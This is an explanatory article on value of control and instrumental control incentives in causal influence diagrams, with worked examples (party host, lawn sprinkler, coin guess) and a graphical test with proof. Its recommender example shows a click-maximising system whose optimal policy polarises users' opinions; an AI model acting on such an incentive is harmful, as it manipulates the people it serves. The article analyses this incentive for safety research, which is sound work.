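# Value of control and instrumental control incentives in causal graphs

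## Decisions, causes and counterfactuals in one graph

Value of control and the instrumental control incentive are two concepts from the formal study of decisions, each concerning one decision-maker and one variable in its surroundings. The variable has value of control if the decision-maker would be better off if it could also set that variable, even if it has no real means of doing so. There is an instrumental control incentive on the variable if the decision it actually has affects its success by changing that variable. A variable can have value of control without an instrumental control incentive. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) describes a chess program that would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, so the power to set that variable would be valuable to it. But if no move can make the opponent resign, none of the program's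 moves helps it by causing a resignation.

Decision analysts, who study how people can choose well under uncertainty, were already using the concept of value of control in the 1980s. They drew diagrams to help people make decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) added the instrumental control incentive and used such diagrams to predict the behaviour of machine-learning systems trained to maximise an objective.

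Answering either question requires specifying what causes what, what the decision-maker can see before it chooses, and what it wants. A single graph can represent all of this by combining influence diagrams, from decision analysis, with structural causal models, from the study of causation.

### Influence diagrams

An influence diagram represents a decision problem with nodes and arrows. Analysts have drawn them since the 1970s, partly for their clients' benefit. *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005) opens by complaining that mathematical formalism is a poor way to communicate with the many people without training in it. Chance nodes stand for uncertain facts about the world, a decision node stands for the choice, and a utility node stands for a number the decision-maker wants to maximize on average. If there are several utility nodes, the decision-maker wants to maximize their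 sum on average. Most recent diagrams draw decisions as rectangles and utilities as diamonds.

Shachter, in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, gives the example of a woman choosing a holiday activity. Arrows show that the weather affects the forecast, and that the weather and the activity together affect her enjoyment. Another arrow, from the forecast to the activity, means only that she will have seen the forecast before she chooses. Shachter warns against treating the arrows into a decision as a list of what the decision "depends upon", since everything in the diagram bears on making it well. The weather matters a great deal to her choice although no arrow joins the two directly, and she can ignore the forecast after seeing it. A missing arrow is more restrictive. With no arrow from the weather to the activity, she cannot see the weather itself when she chooses,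 so no rule for choosing can refer to it.

A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it, and its descendants are the nodes that can be reached from it along a directed path, which follows the arrows forwards. The graph is acyclic, meaning that no directed path leads from a node back to itself. An acyclic graph can still represent feedback if each variable has a date. For example, prices affect the quantities that people buy, and those quantities affect prices, so Shachter dates both variables and lets today's price and quantity affect tomorrow's.

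The analyst gives every chance and utility node a probability distribution for each combination of its parents' values. The decision node gets none, because the decision-maker chooses a policy for it, which is a rule that picks a decision for each possible observation. With two possible forecasts and two possible activities, she has four policies, since she can pick either activity regardless of the forecast or match activities to forecasts in two ways. Each policy determines the probability of every combination of events, and therefore her expected enjoyment, so she can compare the four by that value.

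The scheme has barely changed since. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a paper about getting AI systems to report what they know, uses the same three types of variable and gives arrows into decisions the same meaning.

### Structural causal models

An ordinary influence diagram determines the effects of the decision, but not necessarily the effects of intervening on other nodes, which are what value of control concerns. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, sort questions about the world by the activity they involve: seeing, doing or imagining. A driver who wonders whether she will avoid an accident if she brakes hard is asking about doing. If she wonders afterwards whether braking hard prevented the accident, she has to imagine the same drive without the hard braking.

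*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) uses a garden sprinkler to illustrate the difference between observing a variable and setting it. The sprinkler is on half the time. The grass is healthy with probability 0.9 when the sprinkler is on and 0.1 when it is off. Someone who sees healthy grass should therefore put the probability that the sprinkler is on at 0.9. If they instead make the grass healthy by laying fresh turf, they learn nothing about the sprinkler, and the probability stays at 0.5. Causal modellers write this intervention as do(H = 1), to distinguish it from observing healthy grass, H = 1.

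For imagining, even a complete list of such probabilities is too little. Suppose a gardener thinks that 90 per cent of lawns are healthy only with watering and the other 10 per cent only without it. Her neighbour thinks that 80 per cent need watering, 10 per cent are healthy whatever happens, and 10 per cent are never healthy. They agree that a running sprinkler gives healthy grass 90 per cent of the time and an idle one 10 per cent of the time, so no experiment with the sprinkler could settle their dispute. Now they come across a healthy lawn, without knowing whether its sprinkler is on, and ask whether it would be healthy with the sprinkler on. The gardener's answer is yes with probability 0.9, because by her lights one healthy lawn in ten is of the sort that watering would ruin. The neighbour's answer is yes for certain. This lawn is plainly not one of the hopeless ones, and all the others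 do well with water. (The pair of models is Carey's, with one change. Carey gives the neighbour's shares as 90, 5 and 5 per cent, but then a running sprinkler would give healthy grass 95 per cent of the time, and an experiment could tell the models apart after all.)

The gardener and her neighbour disagree about the mechanism. A structural causal model, as formulated by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, makes the mechanism explicit by moving all the randomness into background variables. Each variable of interest V has its own background variable ε_V, which stands for whatever the modeller has left out, and a deterministic function f_V, which gives the value of V from the values of its parents and ε_V. The model also includes a probability distribution over the background variables, which are independent of one another.

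The values of the background variables determine the values of all the other variables, which can be calculated by following the arrows and applying each function in turn. The probability of an event is the total probability of all the background settings that lead to it. In the garden example, the type of lawn is the background variable for the grass.

An intervention replaces one variable's function and leaves the others unchanged. A hard intervention, do(X = x), replaces f_X with the constant x, so X no longer depends on its usual causes. A soft intervention replaces f_X with another function g_X of the same parents and background variable. Soft interventions include hard ones, since a function may ignore its inputs, but they also allow X to respond to its causes in a new way. They cannot make X respond to anything that was not already a cause of it.

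The value that another variable Y takes after do(X = x) is its potential response, written Y_x. After a soft intervention, the subscript is g_X instead. In either case the background variables keep their values, so Y and Y_x describe the same lawn without and with the intervention. This makes the comparison counterfactual. Comparing a group of watered lawns with a group of dry ones would not have settled the neighbours' dispute, because the two groups contain different lawns.

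### Adding a decision

A structural causal influence model (SCIM, pronounced "skim") combines the two ingredients. Carey and colleagues introduced it under this name, and Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to the "functional influence diagram" that Philip Dawid proposed in 2002. A SCIM starts from a causal influence diagram, which is an influence diagram where every arrow stands for a direct cause, except the arrows into the decision, which still represent observations. (Influence diagrams that meet only a weaker standard of causality can give wrong answers about control.) The modeller then adds a background variable for every node, a probability distribution over these variables, and a function for every node except the decision. Each variable has finitely many possible values, utilities are real numbers, and no arrow leaves a utility node. The later definition in Carey's thesis distinguishes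 causes from observations from the start, using a separate list of what each decision observes.

A policy π supplies the decision node's missing function. It takes the values of the observed variables and the decision's own background variable ε_D, and returns a decision. The background variable lets the decision-maker choose at random. Once π is in place, every node has a function, and the result, written M_π, is an ordinary structural causal model.

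Fixing the policy makes it possible to compute counterfactuals about a decision problem. A counterfactual compares what happens with what would have happened, and what happens is generally undetermined until the policy is fixed. In M_π, each setting of the background variables determines what happens, and the definitions of interventions and potential responses apply unchanged. Variables that are not descendants of the decision are simpler because their probabilities are the same under every policy. For example, the holidaymaker's plans do not affect the weather.

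E_π[U] denotes the expected total utility in M_π. A policy is optimal if no other policy gives a higher E_π[U]. Policies can tie, so a model can have several optimal policies, and they may behave quite differently.

The basic theory deals with a single decision. Everitt and colleagues point out that this is enough to model supervised learning, where a system predicts a label from an input, and bandit problems, where a learner picks among options with uncertain payoffs. It also covers some long sequential tasks, if the modeller treats the choice of a whole policy as one decision.

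### A recommender and its user

*Agent Incentives* gives the example of a system that recommends posts to a user. Its designers want it to earn clicks by suiting the user's interests, but do not want it to show polarising content in order to make the user click more predictably. A small version of the problem has three variables. The decision D is the post, either neutral or polarising. O is the user's opinion after seeing it, either polarised or not. The utility U is the number of clicks. Arrows run from D to O, from D to U and from O to U. The recommender observes nothing before it chooses, so a policy is a choice of post or a lottery between the two.

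Some illustrative numbers make the problem concrete. Suppose the opinion becomes polarised with probability 0.8 after a polarising post and 0.1 after a neutral one. A neutral post earns 5 clicks and a polarising one 4, and a polarised user clicks 3 more times in either case. The expected clicks are:

- neutral post: 5 + 0.1 × 3 = 5.3
- polarising post: 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 6.4

The polarising post is therefore optimal, although it is the less attractive of the two on its own. Showing it with probability p yields 5.3 + 1.1p in expectation, which is highest at p = 1, so always showing it is the only optimal choice.

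A full structural model also needs a function f_O, which the two probabilities do not determine, for the same reason that probabilities did not settle the dispute about lawns. A simple choice is to let ε_O be a whole number from 1 to 10, each equally likely. A neutral post polarises only users with the number 1, and a polarising post polarises users with numbers 1 to 8. This divides users into three groups.

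| ε_O | Share of users | After a neutral post | After a polarising post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | polarised, 8 clicks | polarised, 7 clicks |
| 2 to 8 | 70% | not polarised, 5 clicks | polarised, 7 clicks |
| 9 or 10 | 20% | not polarised, 5 clicks | not polarised, 4 clicks |

The optimal policy always shows the polarising post. With this policy inserted, a user with ε_O = 5 has a polarised opinion O, and U is 7. Under do(D = neutral), the potential responses are O_neutral = not polarised and U_neutral = 5, so this user would have kept a moderate opinion and clicked two fewer times had they seen the neutral post. A user with ε_O = 10 would have clicked one more time with the neutral post. The polarising post is therefore better for clicks only on average, gaining 2 from each of 70 per cent of users and losing 1 from each of the rest.

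Some counterfactuals, but not all, depend on the choice of f_O. Of the users whom the polarising post has polarised, seven in eight would have stayed moderate after a neutral one. If the two posts' effects on a user were independent, the proportion would be nine in ten, but the averages would still be 5.3 and 6.4.

An intervention can also set a user's opinion directly, bypassing the post. Under the same policy, do(O = polarised) gives 7 clicks from every user, including those whom no post would have polarised. The instrumental control incentive depends on a finer change, a nested counterfactual that gives each user the opinion they would have had after a different post while leaving the post they see unchanged.

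A media literacy course that makes users harder to sway would be a soft intervention, because the opinion would have the same causes but respond to them differently. If a polarising post then polarises only users with ε_O from 1 to 3, it gets 4 + 0.3 × 3 = 4.9 clicks on average. The neutral post still gets 5.3, so it becomes optimal. This switch happens when the chance of polarisation after a polarising post drops below 13/30, or about 0.43, but the graph keeps the same three nodes and three arrows.

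## Value of control in decision analysis

After drawing an influence diagram with a client, a decision analyst usually wants to know which of its uncertainties matter. One way to find out is to imagine a clairvoyant who can reveal a variable before the client decides, and to calculate the most the client should pay for this. Ronald Howard defined this amount in 1966 as the value of information, also called the value of clairvoyance. To calculate the value of control, the analyst instead imagines a wizard who can change the variable. Shachter and Heckerman define this value in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control* as the most a decision-maker should pay the wizard for the best possible control of the variable's distribution.

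The concept was already more than twenty years old when their chapter appeared in 2010. According to Everitt and colleagues, Shachter's 1986 article *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* contains a definition and an incomplete graphical test. The article also gives an algorithm that solves a diagram by removing its nodes until a single value remains. This algorithm is useful for calculating both the value of information and the value of control, because each is the difference between the values of two diagrams, one with the clairvoyant or wizard and one without. James Matheson covered both calculations in his 1990 chapter *Using Influence Diagrams to Value Information and Control*.

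The difference in value is the right price only for some people. Shachter and Heckerman assume a decision-maker who maximises expected money or has an exponential utility function, so her aversion to risk does not depend on how rich she is. Paying the wizard might change how anyone else judges the gamble.

### Sun, rain and a barometer

Suppose a host has to choose between an outdoor and an indoor party before she knows the weather. The payoffs are in money, and she wants the highest expected payoff.

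| | Sun (probability 0.4) | Rain (probability 0.6) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| Indoors | 40 | 50 | 46 |

Without help, she should stay indoors, where her expected value is 46. If a clairvoyant tells her the weather first, she can go outdoors in the sun and stay indoors in the rain. Her expected value is then 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70, so clairvoyance adds 24. If a wizard made the weather sunny, she would get 100 for certain, so control adds 54.

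Control is worth more than clairvoyance here because the clairvoyant may predict rain. Howard suggested another measure, the value of revelation, which makes the comparison exact. It is the increase in the decision-maker's expected payoff when she learns that a variable has taken its most desirable value. News of sun raises the host's expected payoff from 46 to 100, a gain of 54. News of rain raises it only to 50, a gain of 4. The clairvoyant predicts sun with probability 0.4, so consulting him is worth 0.4 × 54 + 0.6 × 4 = 24. An average of gains cannot exceed the largest of them, so clairvoyance is never worth more than revelation of the best value. The host's payoff on a sunny day is the same whether she chose the weather or only learned of it, so control is worth as much as revelation.

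This last step fails for a barometer. Suppose a barometer in the hall always points to "fair" before sun and to "stormy" before rain, and the host has not looked at it. Reading it would be as good as asking the clairvoyant, and would add 24. Pushing the needle to "fair" would add nothing. The needle responds to the weather but does not affect it, so the chance of sun would still be 0.4 and the host would still do best indoors, with 46. Finding the needle at "fair" is worth 54 to her, but only if she did not put it there. In a similar example from Shachter, a mission needs a full fuel tank. A gauge that reads full is evidence of a full tank, but moving its pointer does not help complete the mission.

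Control over a variable can also be valuable when information about it is useless. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends how much a person should eat, using the step count from a fitness tracker. If the system already knows the full details of the tracker's firmware, information about the engineer who designed it cannot improve the recommendation. But a better engineer could have produced a better tracker, and so better recommendations.

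### Howard canonical form

Both measures become harder to define when the decision affects the variable, unlike the host's decision, which cannot affect the weather. A smoker deciding whether to quit cannot first find out whether he will get lung cancer, because the answer may depend on his decision. In the diagram, an arrow from the cancer to the decision would create a cycle.

Howard's solution was to separate the part that the decision plays from the part that chance plays. Heckerman and Shachter (1994), in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, show how this works for the smoker. They add a variable for the mechanism that connects smoking with cancer, and it has four possible states:

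- he gets cancer only if he smokes
- he gets cancer only if he does not smoke
- he never gets cancer
- he gets cancer whatever he does.

Like the types of lawn in the garden example, these states are unaffected by the decision, and the state and the decision together determine whether he gets cancer. A diagram is in Howard canonical form if it is causal and every variable downstream of a decision is a deterministic function of its parents. All the uncertainty is then in variables that the decision cannot affect, so a clairvoyant can reveal any of them without creating a cycle. No clairvoyant exists in practice, but a laboratory test of how susceptible the smoker's lungs are would give evidence about the mechanism. He should never pay more for the test than clairvoyance about the mechanism is worth.

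In a second example, the recommender cannot observe the user's opinion before choosing a post that will influence it, but it could in principle learn the user's number ε_O, which determines how the opinion would respond to each post. It would then show the neutral post to users with the numbers 1, 9 and 10 and the polarising post to the rest, and the expected number of clicks would be 0.1 × 8 + 0.7 × 7 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.7. The expected number without this knowledge is 6.4, so clairvoyance about the user's susceptibility adds 0.3 clicks.

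Control must be modeled in canonical form because the wizard's task is otherwise ambiguous. "Controlling the cancer" could mean deciding whether the smoker gets cancer or deciding how cancer depends on his smoking. If that dependence, the mechanism, is its own variable, an analyst can model the wizard as an extra decision that sets only the mechanism. If the wizard set it to "never", the smoker could keep smoking without getting cancer.

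The diagram must also be causal, because ordinary influence diagrams represent probabilistic dependence and can omit a real effect that leaves the probabilities unchanged. Heckerman and Shachter (1995), in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, give the example of a bet on a fair coin. The gambler wins with probability one half whether he calls heads or tails, so a diagram containing only the bet and the result needs no arrow between them. Yet on any toss, a different call would have reversed the result. The canonical diagram includes the coin and makes the result a function of the coin and the bet. It is then clear that a wizard could help the gambler by making the coin land heads and letting him call heads.

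The 1995 paper also extended Howard's form, which had covered only how variables respond to decisions. Heckerman and Shachter introduced mapping variables that can also describe how one chance variable responds to another. In their main example, a doctor recommends a treatment, the patient may or may not take it, and she may or may not recover. One mapping variable describes how her behaviour depends on the recommendation, and another describes how her recovery depends on the treatment. The second is a problem if she would take the treatment whatever the doctor recommends, because none of the doctor's possible decisions would then reveal whether she would have recovered without it. Heckerman and Shachter therefore require the model to include an intervention that sets the treatment directly, even if nobody could carry it out.

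Canonical form requires the analyst to specify more probabilities. An ordinary diagram needs two to describe how a patient responds to a recommendation, one for each recommendation, but the mapping variable has four states and so requires three probabilities. In general, if a variable has r values and its causes have q combinations of values, there are r^q mappings. The statistician Philip Dawid objected in 2002 that this forces modellers to specify deterministic relationships about which they may know nothing, and that these can change the answers to counterfactual questions. His objection applies to the value of clairvoyance about a mechanism. If the two posts' effects on a user were independent, the recommender's gain from knowing the mechanism would be 0.34 instead of 0.3, although all the observable probabilities would be the same.

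### Purity and quality

By this time, analysts calculated the value of information and the value of control separately. In *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations*, Matheson and Matheson (2005) treat both information and control as interventions that modify the structure of a decision problem, and describe each intervention by its purity and quality.

A pure intervention affects other variables only through the variable it targets. Shachter and Heckerman illustrate an impure intervention with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for wealth and receives it through the death of his son. He had imagined an intervention on his wealth alone, but the one he got also affected his family's safety, and both matter to his happiness. Impure interventions are common. For example, a software upgrade that fixes some bugs may introduce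 new ones, so its effect on quality is not just the effect of fixing the old bugs. Whether an intervention is pure can also depend on the person. Heckerman and Shachter imagine giving somebody a large sum of stolen money and telling them where it came from. This is an intervention on wealth alone if the recipient does not care how they became rich, but for most people, knowing the money was stolen would directly reduce their happiness.

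Because pure control is an idealisation, Matheson and Matheson turned to Howard canonical form, where the object of control is explicit. They used it to clarify what a control intervention is and to correct how analysts had calculated its value.

Quality, a number between 0 and 1, measures how close an intervention comes to perfect control. Matheson and Matheson worried about cases where perfect control would be worth a great deal but slightly imperfect control is worth little. In such cases, an analyst who calculates only the value of perfect control might recommend an expensive programme that could never achieve it. Since quality does not depend on the units of value, it can also be used to compare very different applications.

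The party example shows how the price of control can depend on its quality. Suppose, as a simple model, that a wizard's spell works with probability q and otherwise leaves the weather to chance. If the host asks for sun, its probability rises to 0.4 + 0.6q, and an outdoor party is worth 40 + 60q. Compared with her original 46, she gains 60q − 6, which is positive only if q is above 0.1. Asking for rain and staying indoors gains her 4q, even when q is very small, because rain is slightly better than sun for an indoor party. She should ask for rain if q is below about 0.107 and for sun if it is higher.

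A forecaster can also have a quality q, the probability that he reports the true weather. Otherwise he makes up a report, saying "sun" with probability 0.4 and "rain" with probability 0.6. His reports are worth 26.4q − 2.4 to the host if q is above 1/11, and nothing if it is lower.

| Quality q | Gain from controlling the weather | Gain from a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 6.0 | 2.9 |
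| 0.5 | 24.0 | 10.8 |
| 1 | 54.0 | 24.0 |

In this model, a wizard of quality 0.1 is worth less than one hundredth as much as a perfect one, and a wizard of quality 0.2 is worth only a ninth as much. The first improvements in quality add little value because they don't make an outdoor party attractive. A wizard who succeeds half the time is worth as much to the host as a perfect clairvoyant.

### Forcing a value or choosing a mechanism

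The wizard at the party only needs to force the weather to one value, because the weather has no causes in the model. For a variable that does have causes, Shachter and Heckerman distinguish the value of do from the value of control. The value of do is what the decision-maker gains if someone forces the variable to its best single value, so that its causes no longer affect it. The value of control is what she gains if someone chooses the best way for the variable to depend on its causes.

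A guessing game shows how far apart the two can be. An agent guesses the result of a fair coin toss and earns 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Before guessing, it observes a signal that says "heads" or "tails". The signal could depend on the coin, and the graph has an arrow from the coin to the signal, but at present the signal is random noise. The agent can therefore expect only 0.5. There are four deterministic ways to connect the signal to the coin:

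| Rule for the signal | Agent's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Always "heads" | 0.5 |
| Always "tails" | 0.5 |
| Report the coin | 1 |
| Report the opposite of the coin | 1 |

Forcing the signal to a fixed value means choosing one of the first two rules, and neither helps, so the value of do is 0. Making the signal report the coin adds 0.5, as does making it always wrong, since the agent can guess the opposite. If the graph had no arrow from the coin to the signal, no rule could use the coin, and the value of control would also be 0.

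In Shachter and Heckerman's example, a company has to stock its warehouse after seeing a forecast of demand but before knowing the demand itself. Fixing the forecast at "highest demand" will not increase profits. The company would like a better forecast, which at best would be as good as clairvoyance about demand. Controlling the forecast can be worth that much only if the forecast has at least as many possible values as demand. For example, suppose the agent in the guessing game has to guess the roll of a die instead of a coin, and still observes a signal with two values. The best possible signal splits the six faces into two groups, which raises the chance of a correct guess from 1/6 to 2/6, whereas clairvoyance would raise it to 1. A signal with more values makes more work for the analyst, because the number of possible rules for setting it from demand grows quickly. With ten levels of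 demand and ten possible forecasts, there are ten billion rules.

If the forecast was already useful, forcing it to one value does harm. The host who relies on an accurate barometer gets 70, and jamming the needle would reduce that to 46. The host would pay nothing for this intervention, so its value is zero. Choosing the best mechanism under control cannot do harm, because the existing mechanism is always available. The value of control is also never lower than the value of do, because a mechanism can ignore the variable's causes.

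Shachter and Heckerman prove that the two measures agree if the variable's causes are irrelevant to the outcome once the variable is known. The best value to choose is then the same whatever the causes are, so a rule that depends on the causes can do no better. In their example, exposure to a disease leads to infection, which affects health. If exposure has no other effect on health, the best way to control infection is simply to prevent it. The coin does not satisfy this condition because it affects the signal and also determines which guess is correct.

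Under the same condition, revelation is worth as much as do and control, but otherwise its value can be very different from theirs. Shachter and Heckerman compare setting one's income tax to zero with learning that one will pay no tax, which may mean that one has lost one's job. Suppose that a worker has a 90 per cent chance of earning 100 and paying 30 in tax, and otherwise earns and pays nothing. His expected disposable income is 63. Setting the tax to zero would raise it to 90, a gain of 27, but learning that the tax will be zero would lower it to zero. The best news he can get about his tax is that he owes 30, which raises his expected disposable income by 7.

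### The soft-intervention definition

Tsai-Ching Lu and Marek Druzdzel used the term "value of intervention" in *Causal Models, Value of Intervention, and Search for Opportunities* (2002) and argued that it was a more general concept than value of control. In 2019 Everitt and colleagues disagreed, calling the claim "seemingly" incorrect and the term a new name for the old concept. It is hard to see how a concept could be much more general, because the wizard can already force any value and make the variable depend on its causes in any way. A stronger intervention would have to give the variable new causes.

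Everitt and colleagues formalise the wizard's power as a soft intervention. In the notation of structural causal influence models, the value of control of a variable X is

max over π and g_X of E_π[U_{g_X}] − max over π of E_π[U].

The first term is the best expected utility when the decision-maker chooses both a policy π and a new function g_X for X. The second term is the best expected utility in the original model. X has value of control if the difference is positive. Earlier analysts had to add a decision node to the diagram for each variable that a wizard might control, but this is unnecessary in a causal influence diagram.

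The 2019 version replaces the conditional probabilities of X instead of its function, but the value of control is the same either way. For any fixed policy, choosing X at random gives an average of the results from its possible values, so it cannot be better than choosing the best value for each combination of causes. Some deterministic rule is therefore always optimal. The analyst can find this rule from the probabilities of an ordinary causal diagram, without assumptions about what would have happened to the same individual otherwise. Dawid's objection to canonical form therefore does not apply to value of control, though it may apply to other counterfactual calculations.

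For the recommender, the second term of the formula is the 6.4 clicks it gets by always showing the polarising post. In the first term, it also controls the user's opinion, O. Polarised users click more after either post, so the best g_O makes every user polarised. The best post is then the neutral one, which gets 8 clicks. The value of control of the user's opinion is 8 − 6.4 = 1.6.

The gain would be smaller if the recommender had to keep its old policy. Polarising every user while still showing the polarising post gives 7 clicks, 0.6 more than before. The other 1.0 click of the gain comes from switching to the neutral post, because the recommender no longer needs the polarising one to influence opinions.

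A variable can have value of control even if the decision-maker has no influence over it. Everitt and colleagues give the example of gravity, which people may wish were weaker but can do little about. The word "control" suggested to them that the agent has such influence within the model, so in 2019 they called a positive value of control an "intervention incentive" instead. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) returns to the older term.

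## Testing for value of control on the graph

Calculating value of control requires all the probabilities and payoffs, which an analyst may not have. The graph's arrows are often easier to establish, because people may know whether one variable affects another without knowing how strongly. Sometimes the arrows alone show that controlling a variable is worthless.

Shachter gave the first test of this kind in 1986. A variable can have value of control only if it is an ancestor of utility, meaning that a directed path leads from it to a utility node. An intervention on a variable can change only that variable and its descendants. If none of these is a utility node, the intervention cannot change the decision-maker's utility. The needle of the unread barometer fails the test because no arrow leaves it. When Everitt and colleagues published *Agent Incentives*, the only more specific test they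 knew of was their own.

Shachter's condition is correct but too weak. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in a series of posts called *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, give an example that shows why. Mr Jones decides each morning whether to run his sprinkler. Before he decides, he sees the weather forecast, and he also sees whether his newspaper has arrived. The grass is the utility node, and the graph has five arrows:

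- weather → forecast
- weather → grass
- forecast → sprinkler
- newspaper → sprinkler
- sprinkler → grass

A directed path leads from the newspaper through the sprinkler to the grass, so the newspaper passes Shachter's test. But its arrival gives Mr Jones no information about how much water the lawn needs.

A numerical example confirms that controlling the newspaper is worthless. Suppose sun and rain are equally likely, the forecast is right 80 per cent of the time, and the newspaper arrives on nine days in ten regardless of the weather. The value of the lawn to Mr Jones, minus the cost of water, is as follows.

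| | Sun | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinkler on | 10 | 5 |
| Sprinkler off | 2 | 9 |

His best policy is to follow the forecast, which gives him 8.3 on average. A wizard who made every day sunny would raise this to 10, and one who made the forecast perfect would raise it to 9.5. A wizard who controlled the newspaper could not raise it.

Controlling newspaper delivery could help Mr Jones if he had a bad policy. If he ran the sprinkler on exactly the days when the newspaper came, he would average 7.3, and daily delivery would raise this to 7.5. But value of control assumes that he chooses the best policy, and he can already get 8.3 by ignoring the newspaper.

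### d-separation

A better test has to detect from the graph when an observation is useless. It can do this using d-separation, a rule for working out whether one variable can carry information about another, given what an observer already knows. The rule checks every path between the two variables, including paths that run against the arrows. How it treats each node along a path depends on the directions of the path's two arrows that meet there.

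- **Chain (A → B → C).** Information passes through B unless the observer knows B. Exposure to a disease affects health through infection, so a doctor who knows whether the patient is infected learns nothing more about her health from her exposure.
- **Fork (A ← B → C).** Information again passes unless the observer knows B. The forecast is informative about the grass because the weather affects both, but not to somebody who already knows the weather.
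- **Collider (A → B ← C).** Information passes only if the observer knows B or one of its descendants. Burglars and small earthquakes can both set off an alarm. They have nothing to do with each other, but once the alarm has rung, news of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely. A call from the security company has the same effect, because the alarm causes the call.

One blocked node blocks a path. Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is blocked, and otherwise they are d-connected. According to Everitt and colleagues (2019), Verma and Pearl proved in 1988 that d-separated variables are independent, given what the observer knows, in every model with that graph. D-connected variables are dependent in at least one such model, though they may be independent in others.

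### Deleting the useless observations

An observation X is nonrequisite if the decision D and the other observations d-separate it from every utility node downstream of the decision. In symbols,

X ⊥ U^D | (Pa^D ∪ {D}) \ {X},

where Pa^D is the set of observed variables and U^D is the set of utility nodes that descend from D. The set after the vertical bar contains the other observations because the only thing that counts is what X adds to them. It contains the decision because the decision-maker wants to know what each possible choice would lead to. The restriction to downstream utility excludes information that she could not act on. If Mr Jones also enjoyed sunshine for its own sake, the forecast would tell him how much enjoyment to expect, but that would be no help with the sprinkler.

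Two paths join the newspaper to the grass. In the first, newspaper → sprinkler → grass, the sprinkler is a known node in the middle of a chain, so it blocks the path. In the second, newspaper → sprinkler ← forecast ← weather → grass, the sprinkler is a known collider, which lets information through, but the forecast is a known node in a chain and blocks the path. The newspaper is therefore nonrequisite. The forecast is requisite, because the path forecast ← weather → grass is a fork whose middle node Mr Jones cannot see.

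The minimal reduction is the graph left after deleting the arrows into the decision from all nonrequisite observations. In the lawn example, this removes only the arrow from the newspaper to the sprinkler.

Everitt and colleagues describe a search that avoids listing every path, which would be tedious in larger graphs. To test an observation, the analyst marks the decision and the other observations, then starts from a utility node that the decision can affect. She moves backwards along the arrows through unmarked nodes. At any of these she may turn and move forwards, and if she then reaches a marked node, she turns backwards again. The observation is requisite if she can reach it. When she tests the newspaper, she goes back from the grass to the weather, forward to the forecast, and back to the weather. Her only other way out of the grass stops at the sprinkler, so she never reaches the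 newspaper.

A small change to the graph can change the result. If rain delays the newspaper, the graph gains an arrow from the weather to the newspaper, and the fork newspaper ← weather → grass makes the newspaper requisite. If Mr Jones can also look out of the window, he observes the weather itself, and this observation blocks both that fork and the one from the forecast. The forecast and the newspaper are then nonrequisite, even if they correlate strongly with the weather.

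An observation can be strongly correlated with utility and still be nonrequisite. The 2019 paper adds an estimate of walking distance to its fitness tracker example. The software calculates the estimate from the step count, and the system that recommends how much to eat receives both numbers. The estimate is informative about the user's physical activity, but only through the step count, which the system already has. The estimate's arrow into the decision is therefore removed, and a more accurate estimate would have no value.

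### The theorem

A graph admits positive value of control for a non-decision variable X if X has positive value of control in at least one model with that graph. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph with a single decision meets this condition if and only if the graph's minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to a utility node.

To apply the theorem, the analyst first deletes the arrows from nonrequisite observations and then applies Shachter's earlier condition to the remaining graph. In the lawn example, the weather meets the condition through its direct arrow to the grass, and the forecast meets it through the sprinkler. The grass also meets it, because a path may have length zero. The newspaper does not, because it has lost its only outgoing arrow.

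The first step of this procedure follows paths in both directions, and the second follows them only forwards. Everitt and colleagues explain the difference with rain and wet ground. Each is evidence of the other, but influence runs only from the rain to the ground.

The arrows must therefore show what actually causes what. Suppose that the sprinkler's pump runs exactly when its switch is on, that running the pump adds 1 to Mr Jones's utility, and that walking to the switch subtracts 0.3. He can get 0.7 by himself, or 1 if a wizard runs the pump for him. The correct graph has arrows from the switch to the pump, from the pump to utility, and from the switch to utility. But because the pump always matches the switch, an analyst could leave out the arrow from the pump to utility and still predict the right probabilities under every policy. She would then wrongly conclude from the test that control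 of the pump has no value. Everitt and colleagues use a similar pair of graphs to show why the weaker standards of causality in the older literature are not enough for their theorem.

The restriction to a single decision matters mainly for the deletion step. With several decisions, it is harder to tell from the graph which observations are useless, and in 2024 Carey was still working towards a complete test.

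### Why a missing path rules out value of control

The theorem's "only if" half guarantees that the test is sound. If the minimal reduction contains no directed path from X to utility, then X has no value of control in any model with that graph, meaning that replacing X's function with any g_X cannot increase the maximum expected utility.

1. The changed model has the same graph as the original, because g_X uses the same parents as the old function. The same observations are therefore nonrequisite in both models.
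2. The changed model has an optimal policy, π̃, that ignores all the nonrequisite observations.
3. Under π̃, the deleted arrows transmit nothing. Any effect of X on utility would have to follow a directed path in the minimal reduction, and there is none. Restoring X's old function therefore leaves the expected utility of π̃ as it was.
4. The decision-maker could have used π̃ without the wizard, so π̃ cannot give her more than the best she could already get.

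Put together, these steps give

max over π of E_π[U_{g_X}] = E_π̃[U_{g_X}] = E_π̃[U] ≤ max over π of E_π[U].

This holds for every g_X, so the value of control of X is zero.

The second step needs its own proof. Given any optimal policy, Mr Jones can instead act every day as he would if the newspaper had come. The newspaper and the state of the lawn are d-separated given the forecast and his choice, so the expected state of the lawn is the same with or without a newspaper. A choice that is best on days with a newspaper is therefore also best on days without one. This makes the new policy optimal too, and it ignores the newspaper.

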